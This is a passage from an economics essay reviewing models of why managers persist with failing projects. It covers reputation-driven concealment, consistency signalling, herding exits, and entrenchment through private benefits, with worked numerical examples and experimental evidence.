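The argument needs an assumption about how the market judges a manager who stays on unexpectedly. If the market expected every manager to quit by a certain date, it would have no experience of anyone who stayed longer, so it could believe anything about him. Halac and Kremer assume that it would think no worse of him than of a manager who quit, because managers with good projects have the most to gain by staying. Without this assumption, a custom of quitting by a fixed date could persist, since anyone who broke it would look like a failure. Halac and Kremer consider such beliefs unreasonable, but something like them would help to enforce the fixed deadlines that Adner and Levinthal recommend.

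Now consider a manager whose project has just failed. If he stops, he earns nothing more from the project and has no reputation left. If he continues, he loses *λ* − *x* per unit of time on average, but he keeps the reputation of someone whose project has not failed. Early on that reputation isn't worth much, and he stops. It grows with every quiet period, because the managers with failures have been dropping out and those who remain look better and better. At some time *t*∗ it is worth exactly what a bad project costs to run:

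*x* − *λ* + *μ*(*t*∗)*R* = 0.

A manager whose project first fails before *t*∗ stops at once. If the first failure comes later, he hides it and carries on indefinitely. Since nobody stops after *t*∗, the market learns nothing more from seeing a manager continue, and its belief stays at *μ*(*t*∗).

Halac and Kremer illustrate this with *μ*₀ = 0.6, *x* = 0.75, *λ* = 1.8, *R* = 1.2 and *r* = 1. A bad project then loses 1.05 per unit of time. The belief at which concealment begins is 1.05/1.2 = 0.875, or odds of seven to one. The odds start at three to two, and they reach seven to one at

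*t*∗ = ln(7/1.5)/1.8 ≈ 0.86.

Setting the discount rate *r* to 1 only fixes the unit of time. At a rate of 10% a year, one unit is ten years, so managers would admit failures for about eight and a half years and hide them afterwards.

The first-best value of the project is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. The chance that the project reaches *t*∗ without failing is 0.6/0.875, or about 69%. A project that gets that far still has a 12.5% chance of being bad. A bad project will eventually fail, and the manager will then keep it, at an expected loss of 0.675 measured from *t*∗. Multiplying these three figures and discounting the result back to the start gives the loss from the career concern, which is about 0.025, or 8% of the project's value.

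The loss is modest at these values but very sensitive to *R*. If *R* is 1.05 or less, even a perfect reputation doesn't make running a bad project worthwhile, and the manager always stops at the first failure. If *R* is 1.5, concealment begins at about 0.25 and the loss is about 0.136, almost half the project's value. If *R* is 1.75 or more, he never stops, and only 0.03 of the original 0.30 is left.

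The market knows that managers hide failures after *t*∗, and it estimates, correctly on average, that the share of running projects that have already failed will climb from zero towards 12.5%. But it can't tell which projects have failed. Halac and Kremer compare this to the build-up of a banking crisis, in which banks keep renewing loans while investors grow more worried about hidden losses.

### Better prospects and weak signals

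Halac and Kremer show that career concerns can do more harm when most projects are good, even though managers then have fewer failures to hide. The table varies the chance that the project is good and keeps their other figures.

| Chance at the start that the project is good | Time at which concealment begins | Share of bad projects kept after failing | Share of all projects kept after failing | First-best value | Value lost |
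|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 21% | 8.6% | 0.300 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 33% | 10.0% | 0.413 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 57% | 11.4% | 0.525 | 0.057 |

Managers always start concealing failure when the market's belief that the project is good reaches 0.875. The belief reaches that level sooner when a project has better prospects, so a bad project has less time to fail while its manager is still willing to admit it. As the chance of a good project rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the number of bad projects halves, but the share of them that managers keep after a failure nearly triples. The losses also come earlier, so they are discounted less.

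Better prospects still raise the value the project delivers, from about 0.28 in the first row to 0.47 in the last. But the gap between that value and the first best also grows. It is widest when the initial chance that the project is good is exactly 0.875, where managers conceal failures from the first day. Above that, their behaviour can't get any worse, and the loss shrinks as bad projects become rarer.

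For banks, this means managers will renew more bad loans in a boom. Rajan had already argued that admitting a loss hurts a banker more in good times, but good times also bring fewer bad loans, so it wasn't obvious which effect would be larger. In Halac and Kremer's model the first effect is larger, as long as the career concern is neither so weak that managers always stop nor so strong that they never do.

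Their second surprising result is that publishing a forecast of each project's quality can increase the average loss, even though managers can hide failures only because nobody is sure which projects are good. Suppose a project has a 0.7 chance of being good, and a public forecast will raise that to 0.8 or lower it to 0.6, with equal probability. The firm would start the project in either case, so the average first-best value remains 0.4125. But the loss is 0.057 after a favourable forecast and 0.025 after an unfavourable one, which averages about 0.041, compared with 0.037 without a public forecast.

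A favourable forecast does more harm than an unfavourable one does good. The forecast leaves the average chance of reaching *t*∗ at 80%, but it makes concealment start earlier in the cases where the project is more likely to get that far.

With a perfect forecast, the firm would start only good projects, the market would learn nothing new from the manager's behaviour, and the average value would rise to 0.525 instead of falling. The harm from the weak forecast is small in this example, about 1% of the project's value, and depends on the forecast not changing the decision to start. If the forecast kept the firm out of some bad projects, that benefit might outweigh the extra concealment.

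Halac and Kremer relate their finding to stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn. The United States requires individual banks' results to be public. Europe didn't publish them in 2009 but did in later years. Halac and Kremer reject the view that more information is always better, but they don't conclude that supervisors should keep the results secret, since publication has other benefits.

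They also doubt that simply banning the renewal of bad loans would work. They quote a 2013 report in *The Wall Street Journal* on how Chinese banks got round such restrictions. The borrower would repay the bank with a short-term, high-interest loan from an informal lender, and the bank would issue a new loan two or three weeks later.

### When the manager is waiting for a success

Bank loans suit this model because bankers learn more from a default than from full repayment. Developing a new technology is usually a case of good-news learning, because the developer is waiting for a breakthrough. Halac and Kremer show that a manager with a career concern also persists too long in this case, but the pattern is different.

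In the paper's example, the project has an even chance of being good and costs 0.8 per unit of time to run. A good project produces an average of 6 successes per unit of time, each worth 1, and a bad one produces none. The first-best choice is to quit after about 0.64 units of time without a success, when the chance that the project is good has fallen to about 2%. The manager, for whom *R* is 0.9, continues for certain until about 0.77. After that he may quit at any time, and exactly when is partly random.

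Managers without a success must quit at partly random times, because a fixed quitting date would not be stable. If they all quit on the same day, the market would conclude that anyone still working the next day had succeeded, so each manager would stay the extra day to earn that reputation. Instead, they drop out gradually. As they do, the reputation of those who remain improves, which offsets the growing pessimism of managers who still have no success. In the example, about one in eight bad projects never stops.

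A manager who quits in these conditions also reveals less. The market learns that he hasn't succeeded yet, which lowers its belief that the project is good to the level of his own but doesn't prove that the project is bad. The longer he has waited, the lower that belief will be. In the bad-news model, by contrast, admitting that the project is bad ruins his reputation as much early as late.

Better prospects do not necessarily increase the loss. If the chance that the project is good rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the efficient time to give up moves from 0.64 to 0.82, and a good project is more likely to have succeeded by then. Managers who reach that point without a success quit more slowly than before, but the loss still falls slightly, from about 0.042 to 0.041, even though the project is much more valuable. Public forecasts, even weak ones, always raise the value the project delivers because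 they help the manager choose a better time to stop.

Predicting when reputation will distort decisions most therefore requires knowing what kind of news the manager is waiting for. If a project runs quietly until something breaks, the risk of distortion is highest when everyone thinks well of the project. This is not necessarily true when the manager is searching for a breakthrough.

### Where the argument is weakest

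The most important assumption is that the project's results stay private. In Halac and Kremer's main model, the market never learns of a failure unless the manager stops, so he can keep a bad project for ever. Few real projects are that private. Halac and Kremer report that if bad news has some chance of becoming public, their findings are similar except that a bad project eventually ends. The 10-million project example suggests that publicity also weakens the temptation to persist, since publicity raised the manager's threshold from 1/6 to 2/7. This is consistent with laboratory experiments in which Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009, *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*) found that differences in what people know play a key role in when escalation occurs.

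Thomas (2016), in *Career Concerns and Policy Intransigence*, changes this assumption and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. In the model, everyone sees when a project succeeds or fails. Before that happens, the manager receives private hints about which it will be, and her reputation matters only once the project has succeeded, failed or ended. Thomas shows that for many combinations of public and private news, the manager can stop at the right time, even though she has reason to hold on too long, both to suggest that her hints are good and in the hope of a late success. Giving her better private information makes the outcome more efficient, despite widening the gap between what she and the market know.

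Two differences from Halac and Kremer's model probably explain much of this. Thomas's manager gains nothing from looking good while the project runs, and she can't hide a failure once it occurs. Halac and Kremer's model better fits someone who draws a high salary every year because of a project that nobody can check, while Thomas's better fits a politician whose policy will visibly work or not before the next election.

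Private bad news does not cause trouble on its own, either. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (November 2026) studies a principal who sets the pay of an agent doing uncertain work. It shows that if the agent's private finding is bad news, and the absence of news is encouraging, the principal does as well as she would if she could see the finding herself. Further work is wasteful after bad news, and a contract that pays the agent just enough to cover his effort gives him no reason to hide it. Private good news can be more expensive to draw out, because the principal wants the agent to keep working whether or not he has had it. This is nearly the reverse of Halac and Kremer's result, in which bad news causes more trouble. An agent who cares only about his pay and effort loses nothing by admitting bad news, but a manager who depends on the market's good opinion does, and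 Halac and Kremer's model has no contract to compensate him.

In these models, the market also observes only that the manager is continuing. It has no accounts or reports from visitors or engineers, and the manager can't make any statements. At V.C. Summer, however, the managers had reason to doubt the completion dates they gave investors and regulators. If investors believe such statements, a manager can conceal failure by misleading them as well as by staying silent, and the losses may be larger than the models imply. But if the law punishes false statements severely enough, having to speak regularly may force him to admit failure sooner.

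Halac and Kremer's main model also makes the strong assumption that good projects never fail. A single failure therefore proves that a project is bad, and stopping it destroys the manager's reputation completely. Real evidence is usually more ambiguous. Good loans sometimes go bad in a recession, and if the market knows this, a banker who writes one off should lose less of his reputation. Halac and Kremer say their main results carry over to a version of the model in which a project's quality depends partly on the state of the economy and the manager cares only about what the market thinks of his own ability.

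By contrast, Halac and Kremer assume that stopping is irreversible, but find that letting the manager restart would make no difference in their model. In the bad-news case, this is because the only managers who stop are those who know that their projects are bad, so they wouldn't restart them even if they could. Reversibility can matter a great deal in other decisions, such as whether to shut a mine that would be expensive to reopen.

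A manager who knows that he will find it hard to admit a mistake may prefer not to recommend a project in the first place. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) contrasts this excessive caution with the delay that arises when a manager learns privately how a project is going and admitting failure would hurt his reputation. A firm can therefore start too few risky projects and also end too few of those it starts, but records of failed projects would reveal only the second problem.

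In all these models of delay, stopping counts against the manager because it shows that his project was bad. The market gives him no credit for noticing the problem quickly, though people might see a prompt admission as a sign of good judgement.

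## When persistence looks like competence

Whether a manager gets credit for ending a failing project promptly depends on what outsiders think able managers are good at. If they think able managers choose well at the outset, any later change of course counts against him, but if they think able managers learn fast, a change can count in his favour. In Halac and Kremer's model the market judged the quality of one project, whereas in most of the models below it judges the manager's ability, which he usually knows.

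### Bold at first, rigid later

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) study a manager who adjusts his investment in a project as he learns how profitable it is. More able managers receive more accurate information. The market can't see that information, so it judges a manager by how much he changes his investment from one period to the next.

Suppose a firm would normally invest 50 million in a new product. The right amount for this product differs from 50 million by a random sum with a standard deviation of 10 million. An able manager's information about the right amount is typically off by 5 million, and a less able manager's by 20 million. Each manager receives one piece of information before his first investment and another, equally accurate, before his second.

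An honest manager invests his best estimate, and he gives more weight to more accurate information. After the first piece of information, an able manager should move 80% of the way from 50 million to the figure it suggests, and a less able one only 20%. The table shows the typical size (standard deviation) of the changes that follow.

| | Able manager | Less able manager |
|---|---|---|
| First change, from 50 million | 8.9 million | 4.5 million |
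| Second change | 3.0 million | 3.7 million |

An able manager makes a larger first move than a less able one because he trusts what he has learned. His second move is smaller than the less able manager's because his first was nearly right, while the less able manager still has a lot to learn.

Now suppose the market starts with even odds that a manager is able and assumes that he invests honestly. If he first invests 60 million, the market raises its estimate that he is able to 77%. If he stays at 50 million, it lowers the estimate to 33%. If he moves to 60 million and stays there, the estimate ends at 80%, but if he then returns to 50 million, it ends at 38%. A manager with poor information is therefore tempted to make a large first move that his information doesn't justify, and then to stick to it when better information favors going back. He overreacts first and is rigid later because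 he wants to look well informed from the start.

Prendergast and Stole show that managers exaggerate their early information and eventually become unwilling to act on new information, even though the market will learn to expect this. The result holds whether pay rises steeply or gently with reputation. They relate it to psychologists' work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. From outside, the older manager in their model would look much like someone who can't admit to himself that he was wrong.

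Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, points out that a manager benefits from exaggerating only because his reputation isn't at stake in the starting figure. This matters when a new manager takes over a project. Since he didn't choose it, he can end it as a bold first move without admitting a mistake, so he may end a sound project to look perceptive. Replacing the manager removes the bias toward continuing but may introduce a bias toward stopping.

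Speaking up also gets harder over time in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026), which models an analyst who cares about his reputation and chooses when to predict an event. Early predictions are more credible. Any prediction hurts his reputation in the short run, and a late one hurts it more. If he says nothing, his reputation slowly improves.

### When a change of mind is a good sign

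In Li's model, how fast a person's information improves matters as well as how good it is at the start. A consultant tells the owner of a firm whether a project will be profitable, and reports again after receiving better information. The owner then decides whether to invest. Later everyone learns the truth, and the consultant's future pay depends on how able he appears. A smart consultant has better information than a mediocre one at both stages.

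Suppose half of all consultants are smart. A mediocre consultant's first opinion is right 50% of the time, and his second 60%. A smart consultant's second opinion is right 95% of the time. If his first opinion is right only 60% of the time, even smart consultants change their minds in 41% of cases. Consultants therefore gain little by appearing to have known from the start, so both types report honestly.

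If a smart consultant's first opinion is right 85% of the time, he changes his mind in only 18.5% of cases, and a change of mind looks worse. Suppose pay rises in proportion to the chance that a consultant is smart. A mediocre consultant whose two opinions conflict will then repeat the first about 17% of the time. Before the truth is known, a consultant who has changed his mind has a 31% chance of being smart, compared with 58% for one who has been consistent. The penalty for changing course is much the same as in Prendergast and Stole.

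A different pay scale reverses the result. Suppose the owner rehires only consultants who have more than a 60% chance of being smart, and pays them in proportion to the excess. A mediocre consultant would now lose his job even if only his final opinion were wrong, so he loses nothing more by being wrong twice and can gamble that his first opinion was right. With the same information as before, he repeats his first opinion about 72% of the time when his opinions conflict. So many mediocre consultants do this that a consultant who changes his mind is now more likely to be smart (57%) than one who doesn't (49%).

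Mediocre consultants keep repeating their first opinion, even though consistency looks bad until the truth comes out, because a consultant who proves to have been right twice has the best reputation of all. A smart consultant whose second opinion differs from his first doesn't take that risk, because he trusts the second and expects that repeating the first would make him wrong twice.

Li gives a general condition. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the chances that a smart consultant's first and second opinions are right. If the smart consultant reports honestly and the mediocre one's first opinion is worthless, a change of mind is the better sign when mediocre consultants repeat themselves in more than

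(2*p*₀ − 1)(2*p*₁ − 1)

of the cases in which their opinions conflict. In the example this is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Li expects rewards to be steep enough for this when mistakes are catastrophic and the owner will pay far more for the best advice, as in wars and financial crises. In routine work, consistency is more likely to look good.

The argument also requires smart consultants to improve faster than mediocre ones. If mediocre consultants improve faster, both types may repeat their first report, which makes the second worthless. Even a few very able people can make the others defend bad opinions. In one of Li's examples, only one consultant in a thousand is smart. A mediocre consultant's second opinion is right 90% of the time, but he suppresses it about half the time and repeats a first opinion that was pure guesswork, because smart consultants are usually right the first time.

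An owner could avoid this by asking for a single report at the end. The consultant would have no earlier report to defend and would give his latest opinion, but the owner would lose the information in his first opinion. Asking for both opinions at the end doesn't help, because he would make them match. Li concludes that one final report is better when the owner only needs to know which outcome is more likely, and that reports at each stage can be better when her decision depends on a very precise estimate.

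### Persevering for too long

Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation*, study a manager who must decide how long to wait before quitting a project that has produced nothing yet. A bad project never succeeds, and a good one succeeds sooner under an able manager. Nobody knows whether the project is good, and only the manager knows whether he is able. Everyone can see when he succeeds or quits.

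Suppose the project has an even chance of being good. A good project takes an able manager one year on average and a less able manager two. The table follows managers who haven't succeeded yet. The last two columns give the expected rate of success per year for each type of manager at that moment.

| Years without success | Chance project is good, able manager | Chance project is good, less able manager | Success rate, able manager | Success rate, less able manager |
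|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 1.76 | 15% | 29% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

At first the more able manager has more to gain from another month's work, because he is better at making a good project succeed. But he also learns more from a month without success, since he would probably have succeeded by now if the project were good. After about 21 months the less able manager is more likely to succeed, because he has more reason to believe the project is good. Chen and colleagues conclude that perseverance is a sign of strength early on but of weakness later.

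Most models of signalling assume that one type of person always finds the signal easier to send. For example, a long education can prove talent if talented students find every extra year of study easier than others do. On a graph of quitting dates and reputations, a curve can join all the combinations that a manager likes equally well. In the standard models, an able manager's curve crosses a less able manager's only once. Here they can cross twice, because the able manager is more willing to continue before 21 months and less willing afterwards. Economists call this the double-crossing property.

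When each type of manager quits depends on how much extra the market pays for ability after a project has failed. If it pays little extra, and the two types' best quitting dates are far enough apart, each type quits at its own best date. If it pays more, less able managers will want to copy able ones, so able managers have to quit at a date that isn't worth copying. They may then persist too long or give up too soon, depending on whether the relevant dates fall before or after the crossing point.

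When the market pays a great deal for ability, able managers can no longer set themselves apart. They all quit at the crossing point, 21 months in the example, and some or all of the less able managers quit at the same time. No other shared date would last. If everyone quit at 15 months, an able manager could prove himself by staying slightly longer, because he loses less from the extra time than a less able manager would. If everyone quit at 30 months, he could prove himself by leaving slightly earlier. This argument relies on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the market attributes an unexpected quitting date to the type of manager with more reason to choose it.

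The shared date depends on how likely the project is to be good and how fast each type works, but not on what the project costs or what success is worth. An owner therefore has no reason to expect the date to suit her.

Less able managers hold out even longer if reputation also affects what a success is worth, as it does for a start-up founder who has built a prototype but still needs investors. As with Halac and Kremer's managers who are waiting for a success, each departure improves the reputation of those who remain, so less able founders may leave only gradually. They may then stop leaving and run their projects at a loss so that they can eventually quit alongside the able ones. A late success may not help them much. In the example, if the quitting pattern reveals nothing, a success after three years lowers the probability that the manager is able from 50% to 31%. Three years without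 a success lower it only to 46%, because the project may be the reason.

Chen and colleagues use these results to ask who should have the right to abandon a project. An owner who keeps that right has to stop the projects of able and less able managers on the same date, because she can't tell the managers apart. Leaving the decision to the manager is worthwhile only if the date he chooses reflects what he knows. This is more likely when ability is mainly skill at picking promising projects, as in exploratory work where people choose their own topics. Less able managers then tend to quit first.

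When ability is mainly skill at carrying out a project, and reputation matters a great deal, both types of manager quit at the same time. The owner then loses nothing by keeping the decision and stopping on the date that suits her best. This depends on her seeing the project's progress as clearly as the manager does, which she can in the model because success is visible. At V.C. Summer, not letting the managers decide when to stop would have achieved little without better information about the schedule.

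If less able managers hold out too long, the owner can also set a deadline at the date when they should stop, and charge a fee to continue past it. Less able managers then quit, while able managers pay the fee and go on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the "valley of death", the shortage of funds that many start-ups face after their first investment, may have this effect. With only two types of manager, the fee can produce the best outcome, but with more types it generally can't. If able managers quit too soon, a subsidy for continuing works better.

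A fixed end date can also change what observers infer from perseverance. If a politician faces an election before the crossing point, voters see only the period in which persevering looks strong. Chen and colleagues expect this for policies whose effects take decades to appear, including many environmental ones.

### Quitting in a crowd

Managers can also protect their reputations by waiting to quit until quitting reveals less. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models an industry in which each manager knows how much his project would pay if it succeeded, but not whether it can succeed. Outsiders judge his ability by this potential payoff, but they see it only if the project succeeds, so when he quits they have to guess what it was.

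In the paper's main example, potential payoffs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Half the projects can succeed, and those take five years on average. Running a project costs 0.05 a year, the discount rate is 5%, and a manager values a reputation at half the potential payoff that outsiders attribute to him. If outsiders knew the payoff θ, he would quit when the chance *p* that his project can succeed fell to the level at which

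0.2*p*θ = 0.05 + 0.025θ.

The left side is what he can expect to gain from another year's work, and the right side is the running cost plus a year's interest on the reputation he would gain by quitting. The manager of the worst project would quit when *p* reached 37.5%, after about two and a half years without success, while the manager of the best would quit at 25%, after about five and a half years.

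When outsiders can't see a project's payoff, they take quitting early as a bad sign because worse projects end sooner. Managers therefore wait longer to avoid being mistaken for someone worse, and those with better projects have to wait longer still to stand out. The worst project still ends on time, but the best runs 160% longer than it should, for a total of more than 14 years.

Now suppose an event hits the whole industry and forces some managers to quit, however good their projects are. Everyone knows about the event, but only a project's manager knows whether it ruined the project. A manager with a poor project can then quit and hope outsiders will think the event forced him to.

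Imagine 1,000 running projects, evenly spread from worst to best, of which the event destroys 1%. The ten managers who have to quit stand, on average, halfway up the range. If the 90 managers with the worst surviving projects quit too, the average quitter stands about 9% of the way up. This is also where the best of the 90 stands, so he gains nothing by joining them, and anyone better would lose. More generally, if surviving managers would otherwise quit straight afterwards and reveal their true quality, and the event destroys a fraction *q* of projects, the share of the survivors who quit voluntarily is

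√*q* / (1 + √*q*).

For *q* = 1% this is 9%, so ten projects end for every one that the event destroys. Grenadier and colleagues report the same multiple from their full model. They also find that an event that destroys 5% of projects leads 17.5% of the others to close. Larger events cause more closures in total but fewer for each project they destroy.

Managers who expect such an event have another reason to wait, even if their projects are excellent and they have little use for the cover. Once observers know that poor managers are waiting for the event, quitting in an ordinary year looks worse, so everyone delays. If the event would destroy 1% of projects, waiting for it adds about a year to the life of both the worst project (40% of the time it should have run) and the best (20%). This leaves a growing number of projects that should have ended, which Grenadier and colleagues call the "living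 dead". In their example, every project still running after about five years should already have closed.

An outsider who sees many firms close at once may therefore overestimate the damage the event did. The event may not even be bad for the industry. Grenadier and colleagues give the example of polysilicon, the main raw material in many solar panels, whose price fell from $475 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $40 in 2011. The drop helped firms that used a lot of polysilicon but ruined some, such as Solyndra, whose technology relied on other materials. Outsiders could not easily tell which closures the drop had caused.

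Such events can be useful because they end projects that managers would otherwise have kept. They also destroy some good projects, and some managers use them as cover to close sound ones. In the main example, the average manager is best off when an event is expected about every two years. If several AI firms paused at once, each might have similar cover.

The mechanism works only if outsiders cannot check who was hit. If auditors could easily find out, quitting in a crowd would be no safer than quitting alone. Grenadier and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Agarwal and Kolev, who found that chief executives in their first four years were more likely to lay off staff in recession months. This evidence is only suggestive, because newer executives may have more reputation to protect but may also have more old problems to clear up.

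### Whether observers reward consistency

All these managers are guessing what an audience will think of them. In an experiment reported in *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011), participants saw how two people had answered a series of estimation tasks and chose one of them for a further task. They were significantly more likely to choose the more consistent person. The people making the estimates seem to have expected this, because they were more consistent than a comparison group who had nobody to impress. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) reports that consistency was correlated with skill, so the participants who valued consistency had good reason to do so.

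Falk and Zimmermann explain the pressure to be consistent with a simple model. Half of all people, say, know which of two options is right for them, and the rest rely on hints. Someone who relies on hints follows one that is right 60% of the time, then receives a contrary hint that is right 70% of the time. Switching would raise his chance of being right from 39% to 61%. But if everyone else repeats their choice, switching shows observers that he didn't know which option was right for him, while repeating leaves them thinking there is a 50% chance that he did. He will repeat a choice he thinks is probably wrong if fully convincing observers that he knew would be worth at least 43% as much to him as being right.

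In another of their experiments, some people estimated the answer before receiving useful information about it, and others did not. Those who had given an estimate used the information less and earned less. This supports Li's concern about early reports. A board can later check a project's results against an early forecast, but the manager may then defend the forecast instead of revising it.

The study by Dorison and colleagues describes a situation closer to a failing project. In their first experiment, with 429 people, those who read that a chief executive had finished an outclassed product gave him an average integrity rating of 4.10, compared with 3.77 among those who read that he had abandoned it, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. The difference was 0.40 for benevolence and only 0.18 for ability, and the ability difference could be due to chance. Those who read that he had finished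 the product also rated him as funnier, by 0.29 standard deviations, so part of the effect may be a general liking for people who persist.

In the second experiment, 602 people entrusted more money to those who persisted, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. The effects are moderate, and they come from a single decision by a stranger, with small sums at stake. Participants also judged the decision without learning how the product fared, whereas the truth eventually comes out for Li's consultants.

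Umphres (2020), one of Dorison's co-authors, found stronger evidence about ability in four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Participants rated people who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who didn't. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Participants were evidently rewarding people for sticking to a decision, not for a taste for bad projects. The market in Prendergast and Stole's model also rewards sticking to a decision, though the experiments can't show whether participants reasoned about early information or just disliked inconsistency.

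Dorison and colleagues' third experiment suggests that this trust isn't misplaced. Participants chose whether to persist, then decided how much of the money entrusted to them to return. Those who had persisted returned 15% more than those who hadn't, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Dorison and colleagues excluded the 43% of recruits who failed comprehension checks, leaving 1,589 participants, but the results were qualitatively the same with those recruits included. Being observed had no detectable effect on persistence, though the estimate is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

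Falk and Zimmermann did find that an audience made people more consistent. Their audience was choosing whom to hire for a similar task, so participants could more easily see the reward for consistency. A manager whose superiors decide his next post is probably closer to that situation.

Dorison and colleagues recommend that organisations reward people for weighing costs and benefits at important decision points, so that people don't lose trust by quitting. That may be hard if persistence really is evidence of character. A board that wants managers to admit failure promptly would have to persuade them that it judges them on something else, such as how quickly they acted once the evidence changed.

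## Private stakes, pay and repeated refinancing

Some managers would keep a failing project alive even if stopping it did not reflect on their ability, because of their pay, what they would lose with the project, or what they expect their funders to do next. A board that judged managers only by how quickly they acted on bad news would therefore not end every kind of delay.

### Closing later than the owners would

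A project can give its manager staff and standing that its owners don't share. Economists call these private benefits of control. In the 10-million project, they were enough to make the manager want to continue whatever the odds. But a board that knew the odds and could easily intervene would overrule him, so private benefits delay a halt only when owners are badly informed or find it hard to intervene.

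*A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) models a firm whose shareholders find it expensive to remove the managers. It leaves out benefits such as status and lets managers take some of the firm's cash, so the value of a manager's position can be calculated. The firm operates in a declining market and costs *f* a year to run. Closing it releases capital of *K*, which belongs to the shareholders. Everyone can see how the business is doing and agrees about its prospects. The shareholders could remove the managers, but there are many shareholders, and organising would leave them with only a fraction *α* of the firm's value. The managers therefore pay them just enough to keep them from acting, and take the rest.

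For a firm with nothing to recover on closing, the exit threshold was a multiple of its running cost *c*. An owner who can recover *K* by closing must also count the return she forgoes by staying open, so for her *c* = *f* + *rK*. In bad times the managers have to pay shareholders a return on only *αK*, so for them

*c* = *f* + *αrK*.

The rest of the formula is the same, so managers close at a lower revenue than the owner would whenever *α* is below 1.

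In the paper's example, taking the units as millions, the capital is 100 million, the running cost is 1 million a year and *α* is 0.7. The discount rate is 5%, and revenue shrinks by 2% a year on average, with a volatility of 0.2. Staying open costs an owner 6 million a year, and she should close when annual revenue falls to 65% of that, or 3.91 million. Staying open costs the managers 4.5 million a year, made up of 1 million in running costs and 3.5 million paid to shareholders, and they close when revenue falls to 2.93 million. Just before closing, they are covering a shortfall of 1.57 million a year with their own money or unpaid work, in the hope that the market will recover.

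When revenue falls to 3.91 million, closing would give the shareholders 100 million. If the managers wait, the shareholders' stake is worth about 93.4 million and the managers' position about 3.3 million. The delay destroys the remaining 3.3 million. Managers delay most in businesses with a lot of capital and low running costs, because they bear the running costs in full but only part of the cost of the capital. If running costs were 10 million a year, the managers would close when revenue fell to 90% of the right closing level, rather than 75%.

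A golden parachute, here a payment to managers when they close the firm, makes them close sooner. But to make them close at the right time, shareholders would have to give up 30 million of the 100 million, leaving them with 70 million. Their stake is worth 93.4 million if they accept a late closure, so in this example they do best by offering no parachute. They would offer one only if *α* were below about 0.36. At an *α* of 0.2, they would offer about 16 million, and the managers would close at 1.82 million instead of 1.30 million, still far too late. Lambrecht and Myers add that a contract may not be able to define closure clearly enough to trigger the payment, which may be why real parachutes pay out when a company changes hands.

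Debt works better, because interest payments leave managers less to take. With 50 million of debt, the managers in the example would close the firm at about 3.42 million. But managers have little reason to borrow for this purpose, since it would end their income from the firm sooner.

Without debt, a takeover can force closure. Lambrecht and Myers show that a raider, an investor who buys the firm to shut it, would act at exactly 3.91 million. If he captured half the value created, he would pay the shareholders about 98.3 million and keep 1.7 million. Together, he and the shareholders would be 6.6 million better off than if the managers had stayed. Half of that would come from the managers, so stock market gains overstate the value that takeovers create.

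Other buyers are less reliable. The managers of another company might keep the business open and take its cash themselves, unless the debt they took on to buy it forced them to close it. Two companies that each fear being the target may bid too early. If they agree to a merger of equals, closure comes as late as it would have without the merger. These comparisons count only gains and losses to managers and shareholders, so they would miss much of the cost at V.C. Summer, where customers were paying for the delay.

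Some evidence suggests that managers use the freedom that protection from takeovers gives them. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition, but not in competitive ones. Input costs, wages and overheads rose, which Giroud and Mueller interpret as a sign that managers wanted a quiet life. Closing a plant would disrupt that quiet life, so the same wish could delay closures, though the rising costs don't show that it did.

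A change of manager is a better test for distinguishing private benefits from reputation than a response to takeover threats, because takeovers also discipline the managers in Boot's reputation model. A successor has no mistake to admit but inherits all the project's private benefits. If those benefits are the cause, he should hold on as long as his predecessor would have. Guenzel's finding that buyers held on to overpriced acquisitions mainly while the original chief executive remained in office counts against private benefits as the explanation in those cases.

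### Becoming hard to replace

Suppose a manager has a 40% chance of making the 10-million project succeed, but any successor would have only a 25% chance. The project is worth 2 million if he runs it, but the firm should drop it if he leaves. The board will therefore keep both the manager and the project, and he can ask for up to 2 million more in pay. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argue that managers create such situations by investing the firm's money in assets that they can run better than anyone else.

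In their model, the board sets a manager's pay after he has invested and the cost is sunk. His pay depends on how much more the firm would earn under him than under the best replacement. Suppose an investment of *I* million earns 20√*I* million under him and 15√*I* million under the replacement. The firm's net gain is highest, at 100 million, if he invests 100 million. But if he owns 1% of the firm and his pay is 2% of the gap between the two managers' earnings, he does best by investing about 224 million. That raises his pay from 1 million to about 1.5 million. It also lowers the firm's gain by about 24 million, but he bears only 1% of that loss.

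The investment must also be hard to reverse. If the board could resell the assets for what they cost, it could undo the investment and replace the manager. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railway with spare cash whose chief executive is the best person to run it. He will upgrade the line even if shareholders would be better off with a dividend, because the upgrade ties more of their money to his skills. Similarly, a plant manager can make himself hard to replace by always being in the middle of a new project that only he can complete.

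Personal promises can have the same effect. Staff and suppliers may stay with a firm because they trust its chief executive to honour an unwritten agreement. Shleifer and Vishny think this explains why a company's share price can jump when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though firing him would have been a mistake. After his death the firm no longer pays his wage and probably keeps many of his relationships, whereas he would take those relationships with him if the board fired him.

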